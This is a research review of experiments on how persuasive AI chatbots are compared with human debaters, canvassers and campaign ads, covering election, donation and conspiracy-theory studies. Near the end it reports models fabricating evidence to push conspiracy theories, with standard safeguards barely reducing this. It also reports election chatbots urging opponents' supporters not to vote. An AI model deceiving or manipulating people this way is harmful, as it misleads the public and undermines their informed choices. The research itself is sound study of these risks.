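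The debaters did change how they argued. They wrote about 19% more words per message and made 54% more fact-checkable claims per conversation, a rise from about three claims to between four and five. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which is indistinguishable from no improvement (interval −0.5 to 2.5). Measured within each experiment, AI's lead over them was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after it. (The 4.6 in the table is lower than 6.0 because it compares the debaters with AI's average across all three opinion experiments.)

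The same experiment also tested a constrained AI, whose reply speed and length were limited to roughly match the debaters'. Before coaching, the debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. The constrained AI waited about 92 seconds before each reply and wrote about 51 words.

Models follow length instructions only loosely, so the researchers reset the requested length every day. If *E* is the average they wanted, *M* the model's average so far and *p* the share of the data already collected, the new target was (*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*). For example, if they wanted 51 words and the model had averaged 60 over the first 40% of the data, they would ask for (51 − 24) / 0.6 = 45 words from then on. If the model then averaged 45, the final average would be 51.

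Having to type like a person removed the AI's lead over the coached debaters, who were very good and had prepared for weeks. The difference was 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6), and the unconstrained AI beat the constrained version by 4.2 points. This is the most informative result in the paper, because it comes from a randomised change to the AI.

The result doesn't show whether speed or length mattered more, because the researchers changed both together. Someone who waits a minute and a half for each reply may lose interest, whatever the reply contains. The result also has little bearing on practical use, since nobody who deploys a chatbot to persuade people has a reason to slow it down.

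### Does the number of claims explain the lead?

Hackenburg and colleagues think AI is more persuasive than people because its speed lets it deliver more information. They counted fact-checkable claims, as the *Science* study had done, and found about 37 per conversation for the unconstrained AI and 12 for the constrained one. Across 13 conditions, each a type of human persuader or a version of the AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect. They measured the number of claims on a logarithmic scale, so going from 3 claims to 6 counts as much as going from 20 to 40. After they adjusted for the number of claims, there was no longer a clear difference between AI and human persuaders.

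The ratings people gave their persuasion partners support the same conclusion. Slowing and shortening the AI's messages lowered ratings of the strength of its arguments and of how much people had learned by nearly 12 points each. Ratings of how well people felt understood and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell about half as much.

The correlation across 13 averages doesn't show that more claims caused more persuasion because, as in the *Science* study, the researchers never varied the number of claims on its own. The conditions with the most claims also had the longest messages and the fastest replies, and they all used language models, which may also organise an argument better or answer more of the persuadee's objections. Any of these differences would produce much the same correlation. Averaging also removes the variation between individual conversations, so the 89% doesn't measure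 how well the number of claims predicts the outcome of any one conversation.

The claims explanation doesn't easily account for one of the paper's own results. The constrained AI made about 12 claims per conversation and the coached debaters made fewer than five, yet they were about equally persuasive. A claim from a language model may therefore persuade less than one from a skilled debater, perhaps because debaters choose their claims better. Or the long waits may have hurt the AI and cancelled out the benefit of its extra claims.

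Smaller studies also found that AI wrote much more than human persuaders. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote eight sentences for every two from a human persuader and gave practical help, such as recommending vegan brands. Participants also found GPT-4 more pleasant and agreeable, so this study doesn't isolate the effect of information either. In the quiz experiment, Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the human persuaders 14. But when Liu and colleagues tested several features of the text together, only the density of words such as "completely" and "totally" explained a significant part of Claude's lead, and length no longer did. DeepSeek used such words even more often but was less persuasive than Claude, so confident wording cannot fully explain the results.

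Outsiders will find it hard to settle the matter from the published data, which include the measurements and 24 example conversations. The UK AI Security Institute does not allow the remaining transcripts to be shared, partly because people could use them to train more persuasive models. Some models made more accurate claims on average than the human persuaders did, while others made far less accurate ones.

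### Arguing back

AI's lead may also come partly from how people behave when they think they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were chatting with an AI, and others with another participant. In both cases, a language model wrote the replies and was instructed to argue against the participant's initial view. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their opinions more.

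The explanation is what people believe about AI. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, and many described its position as fixed or thought it could not really hold an opinion, so arguing back seemed pointless to them. People who don't defend their view don't rehearse their reasons for it, which may leave them more open to the other side.

Persuadees rated the constrained AI, which was slower and terser, 7.5 points more human-like than the unconstrained one. If they took it for a person, they may have argued back more, and this could explain some of the 4.2-point loss, rather than the missing information. Hackenburg and colleagues can't check this directly because they did not ask persuadees whether they thought their partner was an AI. Most persuadees took part in several conversations, and the question might have changed how they behaved in later ones.

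Other evidence on the effect of believing one's partner is an AI is mixed. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports a study by Tormala and Lu in which people were more receptive to opposing messages they believed came from an AI. They considered an AI better informed and less biased than a person. In the GPT-4 debates of Salvi and colleagues, people who thought their opponent was an AI also moved further towards its side, but they guessed their opponent's identity after the debate, so being persuaded may have influenced the guess.

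By contrast, *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025) found that people who knew or suspected that an AI was involved were more critical of its arguments. In an experiment covered by PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, the effect was about the same whether or not people realised they were talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's AI label also made almost no difference. Their comparison group received no label and may have assumed it was talking to a chatbot anyway, whereas Tomaino's comparison group believed its partner was human. Arguing back less could well contribute to AI's lead, but probably only among people who would otherwise have thought they were talking to a person.

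### Raising money for Save the Children

The petition experiments showed that opinions and actions can respond to different arguments, so the fourth experiment measured donations. The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK and chose a cause that suited them, the charity Save the Children, for which the firm had raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to give concrete facts about what an individual donation achieves. After a conversation that typically lasted ten minutes, the person being persuaded could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity and keep the rest.

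In the revised paper, people who talked with the AI gave 14.7 percentage points more of their bonus than people who talked with a canvasser, or about 15 pence more each. The first version of the paper put the difference at 10.8 points and described the AI as nearly three times as effective as the canvassers. That ratio is much less certain than the difference, because it divides by the canvassers' effect, which could have been close to zero. In that version, they raised donations by 6.4 points over the control group, with an interval from 0.0 to 12.8.

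Persuadees also rated their partners on seven mechanisms that might lead people to give, including emotional appeal and helping them make a concrete plan to donate. They rated the AI higher on all seven, although its instructions covered only the facts about impact. Claude may have used a wide range of techniques without being told to. The ratings may also reflect a halo effect, in which people who liked a conversation, or who had just given money, rated everything about their partner more highly.

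The canvassers were raising money for the right cause, but not in their usual way. Street and doorstep fundraisers talk to people face to face and usually ask for a regular gift from the donor's own income. Here they typed to strangers who were deciding what to do with £1 the researchers had just given them. The result shows that an AI can raise more than experienced fundraisers in a text chat, but a charity deciding whether to replace its doorstep team would need a different trial.

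### Five to ten months later

In September 2026 the researchers invited all the persuadees to a follow-up survey. Typically, ten months had passed since the conversations in the experiments with debaters, and five months since those in the experiment with canvassers on political issues. AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

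AI's advantage over the human persuaders therefore shrank from 5.6 points to about 1.5. In the *Science* study, more than a third of the effect remained after one month, so the two studies suggest that opinions keep moving back toward their original positions long after the first month. A campaign would gain most from holding conversations shortly before a vote or from repeating them, though neither study tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

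The donation follow-up came about four and a half months later. Persuadees received a new £1 and could again give some of it to Save the Children, but the earlier conversation had no detectable effect on how much they gave. This matters less than the decay in opinions, because the charity had already received the first donation. But it suggests that the AI persuaded people to give once without making them lasting supporters.

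The researchers did not preregister the follow-up, and people who answer a survey months later may differ from those who ignore it.

### Typing to strangers for pay

Text lets a language model use its speed. The debaters wrote 54 words in 95 seconds, or about 34 a minute, while people speak at around 150. In a spoken debate they could deliver several times as much information, and an AI would have to slow down to a speed that listeners could follow. If AI's lead depends on how much it can write, that lead should be much smaller in a spoken conversation. Rapport in face-to-face meetings might help human persuaders further, although Hackenburg and colleagues cite recent experiments in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text and attentive listening added nothing.

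The chat platform also slowed the human persuaders in ways that a real campaign would not. It blocked copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text, and persuaders could not start typing until their partner had replied. Campaign workers who text voters can paste in prepared paragraphs. A debater with a file of ready-made evidence might have matched the AI's volume when answering familiar objections.

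All the persuaders were strangers to the people they addressed. A friend, a doctor or a union representative starts with trust that neither a debater nor a chatbot has, so the contest doesn't show whether AI would beat someone the persuadee already knows. The stakes were also low, since persuadees gave up at most £1 and lost nothing by changing an answer about the state pension age.

They also received about £12 an hour to stay and read, which removed the problem of getting attention that Simon stresses. Tom Stafford, quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026), adds that people are naturally sceptical of attempts to change their minds. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that success in experiments has not carried over to the outside world because AI cannot make people listen.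 People can close a chat window with one click, but many find it awkward to shut the door on a canvasser, which gives canvassers at least some means of getting attention.

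## Chatbots and voters

Campaigns that get people's attention still rarely change their votes. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017), by the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, pooled 40 field experiments and found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. Nine new experiments in the paper also found an average effect of zero.

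A campaign with no average effect can still affect some voters. In a summary of their research, Kalla and Broockman (2017) describe how Working America, a canvassing organisation, ran experiments early in a campaign to find persuadable voters and then focused on them. In one state, this won 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting by polls and intuition would have. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* describes a similar pattern online, where one large field experiment found that a social media campaign had no effect on average but did affect particular groups.

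Advertisements look much more effective in survey experiments, where researchers ask participants to watch them. Experiments with political chatbots also take place in surveys, so the fairest comparison is with advertisements tested the same way.

### Elections in three countries

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested chatbots before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, 2,306 participants rated their preference from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump). They chose the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them and wrote about why. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot that argued for either Harris or Trump. The chatbot received the participant's answers, could search the web, and exchanged three rounds of messages with the participant.

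As instructed, the American chatbots also encouraged their own candidate's supporters to vote and gave the other candidate's supporters reasons to stay at home, such as that one vote would not change the result. The researchers told participants the chatbots' real purpose only after the conversation. Nature Asia described participants as aware that the AI would try to persuade them, but the participant instructions that Lin and colleagues published called the AI neutral and non-judgemental.

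None of the three national experiments had a control group without persuasion, so the table shows the gap between people who talked with opposing chatbots. If both chatbots were equally persuasive, each would account for half of that gap.

| | United States | Canada | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Harris, Trump | Mark Carney, Pierre Poilievre | Rafał Trzaskowski, Karol Nawrocki |
| Participants | 2,306 | 1,530 | 2,118 |
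| Gap in candidate preference (0 to 100 scale) | 2.9 | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| 95% interval | 2.0 to 3.7 | 7.5 to 12.6 | 6.7 to 13.2 |
| Gap when the chatbots avoided facts | Not tested | 4.2 | 2.2 |

People who initially opposed a chatbot's candidate moved most. According to Polskie Radio, the Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that chatbots moved opposition voters by 10 points or more in many cases. That figure fits Canada and Poland but not the American presidential race.

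The chatbots also shifted stated vote choice. In Canada, people who had talked with the Carney chatbot were 8.4 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Carney's party than people who had talked with the Poilievre chatbot. In the United States, the corresponding gap for Harris was 3.1 points. The American chatbots raised the stated likelihood of voting among their own candidate's supporters by about 2.5 points on a 0 to 100 scale, but the arguments for staying at home had no measurable effect.

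The researchers surveyed the Americans again more than a month later, and 84% of them replied. About a third of the shift in candidate preference remained. This figure comes from comparing each person's change at the follow-up with their change right after the conversation. Someone who had moved 10 points was, on average, still 3.4 points from where they had started (interval 2.3 to 4.4).

That shows individual changes of mind partly lasted. It is weaker evidence that the chatbots' influence lasted, because it also counts people who changed their minds for other reasons, such as writing out their views. Comparing the two groups directly gave a similar estimate, 26% of the original effect, but it was too imprecise to rule out zero.

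### Why Americans moved less

The most likely explanation is that Americans had already made up their minds about Harris and Trump. A referee for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* noted that presidential nominees are among the best-known politicians, and that Trump in particular inspires strong opinions. Carney, by contrast, had become leader of his party only weeks before the Canadian experiment. Consistent with this explanation, a statistical model that relied mainly on people's starting preferences explained 94% of the variation in their final preferences in the United States, compared with 79% in Poland and 80% in Canada.

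Another experiment by Lin's team makes it unlikely that Americans are simply harder to persuade. The team tested chatbots on about 500 people, using a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs in Massachusetts, a subject on which few voters hear much campaigning. Among people without extreme views, those who talked with a chatbot arguing for the proposal ended up 22.7 points more supportive than those who talked with one arguing against it. Among strong opponents, the chatbot arguing for it raised support by 14.8 points over a control group, whose chatbot argued that cats are better than dogs. Only 99 strong opponents took part, so that estimate is rough (interval 6.0 to 23.7).

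Study design also explains part of the difference between countries. Half of the American conversations were about a candidate's personal qualities, and these moved people by only about 2 points, compared with nearly 4 for conversations about policy. The Canadian and Polish conversations were all about policy, so it is fairer to compare their effect of about 10 points with the effect of nearly 4 points for American policy conversations.

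The choice of model probably mattered less. The American experiment used GPT-4o. The Canadian one divided participants among a GPT model, DeepSeek and Llama, and found no clear difference in how persuasive the models were.

### Facts and accuracy

The Canadian and Polish experiments tested the role of evidence by telling some chatbots not to use facts. This reduced the gap by more than half in Canada and by more than three quarters in Poland. Removing personalisation in Poland reduced the gap by only 1.6 points, which could not be distinguished from no change. Both results agree with what Hackenburg and colleagues found in Britain.

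However, the chatbots forbidden to use facts also asked fewer thought-provoking questions and answered fewer objections in advance. A model that has to avoid evidence may argue badly in general, so the drop in persuasion probably overstates how much the facts themselves contributed.

Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but claims for right-leaning candidates were less accurate in all three countries. Perplexity's AI fact-checker, which had web access, scored statements for accuracy from 0 to 100. In the United States, statements for Trump scored 22.5 points lower than those for Harris. The difference was 6.3 points in Poland and about 2 points in Canada, where it grew to about 7 when the chatbots had to avoid facts.

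Lin and colleagues also had 12 other models write opening replies to 400 of the American participants, and every model was less accurate when arguing for Trump. Vargiu and Nai, in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, suggest that the cause is an imbalance in the information the models contain.

Its size is less certain, because the scores reflect both factual errors and one-sidedness. The fact-checker gave 20 out of 100 to a passage about Trump's education policy, partly because it left out the criticism that school choice takes money from public schools. It gave 0 to a passage praising Harris's transparency, mainly because the passage was subjective. An advocate's statements will often lose points on this scale even when they contain no factual errors.

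The researchers compared the AI fact-checker's scores for 207 news articles with ratings from three professionals. The scores correlated with the professionals' average rating at 0.79, while the professionals' ratings correlated with one another at 0.62. A crowd of 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans also tended to agree with the AI's verdicts on 80 of the chatbots' statements. But the first check used news articles rather than campaign arguments, and the crowd in the second judged verdicts the AI had already given, which may have influenced them. The evidence that the Harris and Trump chatbots differed in accuracy is therefore stronger than the evidence that the gap was 22.5 points.

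Inaccuracy gave the Trump chatbot no obvious advantage, since it moved its opponents less than the Harris chatbot did.

### Against a campaign advertisement

Science in Poland reports that the American effects were about four times those of video advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020, but the two sets of results come from different participants, surveys and years. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) makes a more direct comparison, using two experiments with 19,145 Americans and seven models.

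Experiments in August 2025 tested four models on two issues. The chatbots argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents, and against raising the minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour. Some participants in the immigration experiment watched a 30- to 60-second advertisement instead, and a control group watched a video unrelated to politics.

The chatbots raised the share of people who supported the immigration policy by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for the advertisement.

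The minimum-wage comparison is less reliable because a technical fault meant participants saw a blank page instead of the advertisement. The researchers instead used an estimate from their own earlier study. That study found an effect of 9.7 points, which they reduced to 5.9 to account for differences between the two groups of participants. The chatbots' average effect of 13.6 points is higher than either figure.

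In November 2025 the researchers tested newer models, this time without an advertisement. They assigned each participant a chatbot that argued against their view. The table shows each model's effect in both experiments, in percentage points, with a plain instruction to persuade and with the information prompt from Hackenburg and colleagues' British experiments.

| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
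|---|---|---|
| **August 2025** | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| **November 2025** | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Averaged over both prompts, Claude was the most persuasive model in each experiment, Gemini and GPT came next, and Grok was usually last. But the ranking depends on the prompt. GPT-5 was more persuasive than Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the plain prompt, and fell behind on average only because the information prompt nearly halved its persuasive effect. A campaign would choose the best prompt for its model, so the averages are a poor guide to which company's model would serve it best.

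The loss for GPT is the clearest result about prompts, because it appeared in two models and two experiments. The gains for Claude and Grok were under one point in August and about three in November. They could be due to chance.

To learn what made some conversations successful, the researchers had another model rate 4,790 of them for their use of ten strategies. Calls to action, such as urging someone to phone their state representative, were most strongly associated with opinion change, and GPT-5 used them unusually often with the plain prompt. Sources and numbers were hardly associated with opinion change. Lin and colleagues' analysis of 27 strategies had found nearly the opposite. Factual information was among the best predictors, and explicit calls to vote were less persuasive.

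Neither analysis shows what caused the shifts. A chatbot may be more likely to suggest phoning a representative once the participant has started to agree, so calls to action may result from persuasion rather than cause it. A chatbot will also rebut more when someone resists, which could explain why argumentative conversations did worst. The randomised prompts are better evidence, and they show that asking for information does not make every model more persuasive.

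### Why earlier models only matched advertisements

The same group had found no advantage for chatbots a few months earlier. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) first compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for the immigration policy. Both raised support by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points remained a month later. Whether the chatbot introduced itself as a human or an AI made no difference.

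They then compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with short campaign advertisements on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. Both were equally good at winning people over to their side, but the advertisements did slightly better on a five-point agreement scale. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had also found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than one generic message.

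Chen, Kalla and Le attribute the change to more capable models. That may be right, but the instructions and conversations also changed. In the earlier study, the researchers told the chatbots to listen actively, build rapport and write simply, as canvassers do. In the later one, they told the chatbots only to persuade or to use information. Chatbots typically wrote 258 to 281 words per conversation in the earlier study and 614 to 757 in the later one.

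Both changes were likely to help. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a canvassing-style prompt did worse than a plain one, and that limiting an AI's speed and length removed its lead over expert debaters. Neither study ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the newer prompts, a test that would show how much of the improvement came from the model.

### From opinions to signatures

Lin and colleagues asked people how they would vote but did not check whether they voted. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues measured actions directly in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, though these were easier than voting. Across two experiments, 14,779 UK adults talked with an AI for about seven minutes. The AI tried to persuade them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, while a control group talked with an AI about something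 neutral. To sign, participants had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates. The researchers counted only those who completed every step.

The conversations raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Participants in the first experiment also donated 8 pence more of a bonus to the organisation behind the petition. They clicked slightly more in a tedious task that raised money for it, but that effect was no longer significant when the child poverty petition was excluded.

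The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing had a correlation of 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. Neither correlation differs reliably from zero.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they may seem. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.5 for the correlation based on 15 data points, and from about −0.6 to 0.8 for the one based on eight. The eight strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, from 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points, so there was little variation to predict. Because the correlations compare strategies, they can't show whether an individual who comes to support a cause becomes more likely to sign.

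A better reason to separate opinions from actions is that the conversations tended to change them in different people. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing increased mainly among people who already did. Political scientists call the first effect persuasion and the second mobilisation. Similarly, in the American election experiment, opponents changed their preferences and supporters became more willing to vote. A campaign may therefore gain as much from talking to its supporters as from trying to convert its opponents.

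The petition experiments make it more plausible that chatbots can affect turnout, but signing a petition takes only a minute or two, and participants could do it straight after the conversation without leaving the house. Voting takes more effort and usually happens days or weeks later, when much of the effect may have faded.

### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues' 2025 study also estimated what it would cost to persuade voters with a chatbot. Their figure for advertising, $100 per persuaded voter, comes from four steps:

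1. In the survey experiment, the persuasive video raised support by about 5 percentage points a month later.
2. People pay less attention to advertisements outside a survey, so the researchers assumed that only 1% of this effect would survive. That leaves 0.05 points, or one person persuaded for every 2,000 who see the advertisement.
3. Campaign practitioners said that showing a YouTube advertisement that viewers cannot skip cost about $50 per 1,000 views in the 2024 election, or 5 cents a view.
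4. Two thousand views at 5 cents each cost $100.

For the chatbot, the researchers assumed that the whole 5-point effect would survive, so one conversation in 20 would persuade someone. They tried three ways of getting people to talk, two of them through advertisements on Meta's platforms:

| Recruitment | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisements ($199.74 for 55 conversations) | $3.68 | $74 |
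| Meta advertisements offering $1 ($264.35 for 102 conversations) | $2.64 | $53 |
| Paid participants on Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

The costs per conversation include about 5 cents for running the model. Multiplying each by 20 gives the last column.

The chatbot's apparent cost advantage comes from different assumptions about how much of each effect would remain outside a survey. The researchers had asked 12 experts this question about the advertisement. The median answer was 14% of the survey effect, but the researchers used the lowest answer, 1%. At 14%, advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. At slightly more than 2%, it would cost the same as the cheapest chatbot. If both effects shrank by the same proportion, the chatbot would cost 48 to 74 times as much as advertising.

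Someone who types replies to a chatbot must be paying at least some attention, which is some reason to treat the two differently. But Chen and colleagues found that people recruited through Meta were less willing to engage than those on Prolific. Their count also includes anyone who wrote even one message, and in the campaign that offered $1, only 73 of the 102 people wrote a second.

The term "persuaded voter" also overstates the result, because the 5 points refer to support for a policy on tuition fees. In Lin and colleagues' American experiment, the pro-Harris chatbot raised Harris's vote share by 2.1 percentage points immediately after the conversation. At the same cost per conversation, each vote would cost between $114 and $175, before any of the effect faded. Newer models might lower the cost. If the 20-point effect on immigration that Chen, Kalla and Le measured faded at the same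 rate as the earlier 13-point effect, persuading someone on that issue would cost about $31 to $47.

Reaching enough people is harder still. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering $1, fewer than 1% wrote two or more messages to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing the advertisement to 130 million Americans, about half of all adults, would gain about 57,000 votes. They consider this an upper limit, because people respond more readily to a university than to other senders. Persuading every active American user of Prolific would gain only about 5,500 votes.

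Nearly all of the chatbot's cost comes from recruiting people to talk to it. At 5 cents a conversation and one person persuaded in 20, running the model costs only $1 per persuaded voter. A platform whose users already ask its chatbot about politics would not have to recruit anyone, so it could influence voters far more cheaply than a campaign could.

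## Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

A conspiracy theory explains events as the secret work of a powerful group. Such a theory is true or false, unlike a choice between candidates, so experiments on conspiracy theories can test whether chatbots bring people closer to the truth or only closer to whatever the chatbot argues for. Someone who stops believing that the moon landing was faked, for example, has a more accurate view of what happened. A few conspiracy theories are true, but most of those that people name in these experiments are false.

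This research began with *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Many psychologists thought that people hold conspiracy beliefs to satisfy needs, like certainty or control, so facts would do little to change them. Costello and colleagues suspected that believers had rarely heard evidence that addressed their own reasons for believing. Each theory has many versions, and few human debunkers know them all.

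### The first experiments

Participants described a conspiracy theory they found credible and then the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, condensed each theory into one sentence, which participants rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The analysis left out people who rated their theory below 50. The model received each participant's reasons and rating, along with instructions to persuade them that the theory was wrong. For example, if someone cited the waving flag in the moon landing footage, the model might have replied that a rod along the flag's top edge held it out. The conversation had three rounds and lasted about eight minutes. A control group talked with the model about firefighters, the American medical system, or cats and dogs.

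In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group (95% interval 13.8 to 19.7). In the second, it fell by 12.3 points more. Both differences are roughly a fifth of the original belief. In the first experiment, 27.4% of the people who had discussed their theory ended with belief below 50, compared with 2.4% of the control group.

Most people therefore still leaned towards believing. Robbie Sutton, a psychologist quoted in the Science News article *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*, thinks they still have the needs that drew them to the theory. The effect was also smaller, at 5.8 points, among people who said the theory was extremely important to their worldview. That is smaller than one would expect if only facts mattered, but larger than the older account predicts.

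Participants in the first experiment answered again after ten days and after two months, and the reduction had not measurably faded. In the British experiments, well over half of the shift in political opinions had disappeared after one month. The effects may differ because people who learn why the flag looked as it did have no reason to go back to their old belief, whereas a political opinion depends on many considerations that campaigns keep bringing up.

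In 2026 the journal *Science* issued an expression of concern about the paper, a notice that warns readers of possible problems. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the paper and its published code applied the screening criteria differently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The corrected archive of September 2026, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, includes 2,044 believers in the main analyses, down from 2,190. It still reports a reduction in belief of about 20% that lasted two months. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

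### Facts, conversation or the AI label

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) investigated why the conversations worked by changing one feature at a time. The table shows how far belief fell in each version of the first experiment, which had 1,290 participants.

| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Original | 10.9 |
| Model told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
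| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants told the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Model told to avoid evidence and reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly weaker than the original. A second experiment, with GPT-5.2, replaced the conversation with a single message that answered the participant's reasons. The message had about 79% of the conversation's effect (interval 58% to 101%), so most of the effect doesn't depend on an extended exchange.

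The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the original effect, so tone or framing may still make smaller contributions. The shorter replies, for example, contained about 18 claims per conversation instead of 26. If each claim added 0.3 points, as the association in Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiments suggests, losing eight or nine would reduce the effect by about 2.6 points, which this experiment would probably have missed. The last version removed both evidence and reasoning, and the model turned to stories and appeals to feeling instead, so the effect of facts can't be separated from the effect of the logic that connects them.

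To change someone's mind, facts also seem to need to fit that person. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, recruited believers within days of the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Talking with a chatbot lowered belief in participants' own theories by about 7 points compared with a conversation on another subject, while reading a list of the known facts lowered it by only about one point. Personal data had added little in the political experiments, but even the chatbots without it could respond to what people wrote, unlike a fixed list.

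Very little was known about the man who shot at Trump, so the chatbot relied less on evidence than it does with older theories. It more often urged caution, asked questions and recommended credible sources. Two months later, after a second attempt on Trump's life, people who had had the debunking conversations had about half the odds of believing that the truth would stay hidden from most people. But a similar, preregistered follow-up to the Kirk experiment found no effect on beliefs about a later attack on a church in Michigan.

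In *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks*, a chatbot that supplied no facts and only asked people about their reasons and doubts also weakened their belief in conspiracy theories. Belief also fell when people reflected on their doubts without a chatbot, and it fell by about as much for ordinary statements, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism. This kind of reflection seems to lower confidence in general, even in things that are true. The people most inclined to see conspiracies did not change their beliefs.

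The AI label appears to matter little. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants that they were talking with a human expert, and these participants' belief fell about as much as the others'. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, conclude that chatbots work despite being seen as AI, not because of it. However, across three experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, and even those with low trust shifted by about 11 points. According to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a chatbot corrects misconceptions less well when people think it is politically biased.

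### The same model on the other side

In most of these experiments, the researchers told the model to argue against conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) also told it to argue for them. The paper first appeared in January 2026 as *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, and its revised version reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans.

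Each participant named a theory they were unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a model that argued either for or against the theory. The two system prompts differed only in which side the model argued, and in three of the experiments they allowed it to invent evidence. There was no control group, so the figures below are changes from before to after the conversation. The last column shows the share of the model's claims that an automated fact-checker with web access scored as false.

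| Model | Change when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

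When GPT-4o was free to invent evidence, it was about as effective at talking people into conspiracy theories as out of them. OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference, because the standard model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, as often as the version without safeguards.

In one extreme case, a participant thought the government might be controlling people's behaviour with chemicals sprayed from aircraft, and rated the idea at 49. Standard GPT-4o agreed and supplied fabricated evidence, and the rating rose to 99. In a second conversation during the same session, the same model corrected the false claims, and the rating fell to 10.

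### Accurate claims and later corrections

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by roughly two thirds and left its ability to debunk them about the same. Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of cases in which the model failed to argue for the theory as instructed, often because setting out the facts led it to argue against the theory instead. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in those cases.

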